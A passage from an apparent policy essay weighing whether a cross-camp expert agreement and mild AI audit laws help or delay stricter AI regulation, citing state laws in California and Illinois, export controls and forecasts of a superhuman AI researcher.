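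The signatories claim to speak only for themselves, so none of this makes their agreement false. One commenter thanked them for weakening the argument that nobody needs to be careful because experts disagree, and the agreement does seem to weaken it. It shows that people don't have to believe in superintelligence to support audits, or reject the idea to support the spread of useful AI. It doesn't show that a majority in Congress would vote for either, and opponents of regulation would be the hardest to win over.

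### Could easy measures delay harder ones?

Politicians have limited time, and a government that has just passed an audit law can tell worried voters that it has dealt with AI. AI companies that expect much stricter rules may even support a mild law to prevent them. For anyone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, even a short delay in passing stricter rules could be disastrous.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that radical measures have little chance of succeeding if even the easy ones fail. A country that can't hire enough people to test one model will struggle to verify a treaty covering most of the world's AI chips.

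This is a strong argument about treaties but a weaker one about drastic measures in general. Export controls made Anthropic suspend two of its models at a time when Congress had passed none of the shared measures. A president can restrict one company quickly without first building much expertise, although the result may be clumsy.

The American states offer some evidence that mild laws don't block stricter ones. Illinois passed its own law within a year of California's and added the audits that California had dropped. But a federal law could still stop the states from going further, and the Illinois audits don't begin until January 2028. If the forecast Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues published in November 2026 is right, a superhuman AI researcher will probably exist by then.
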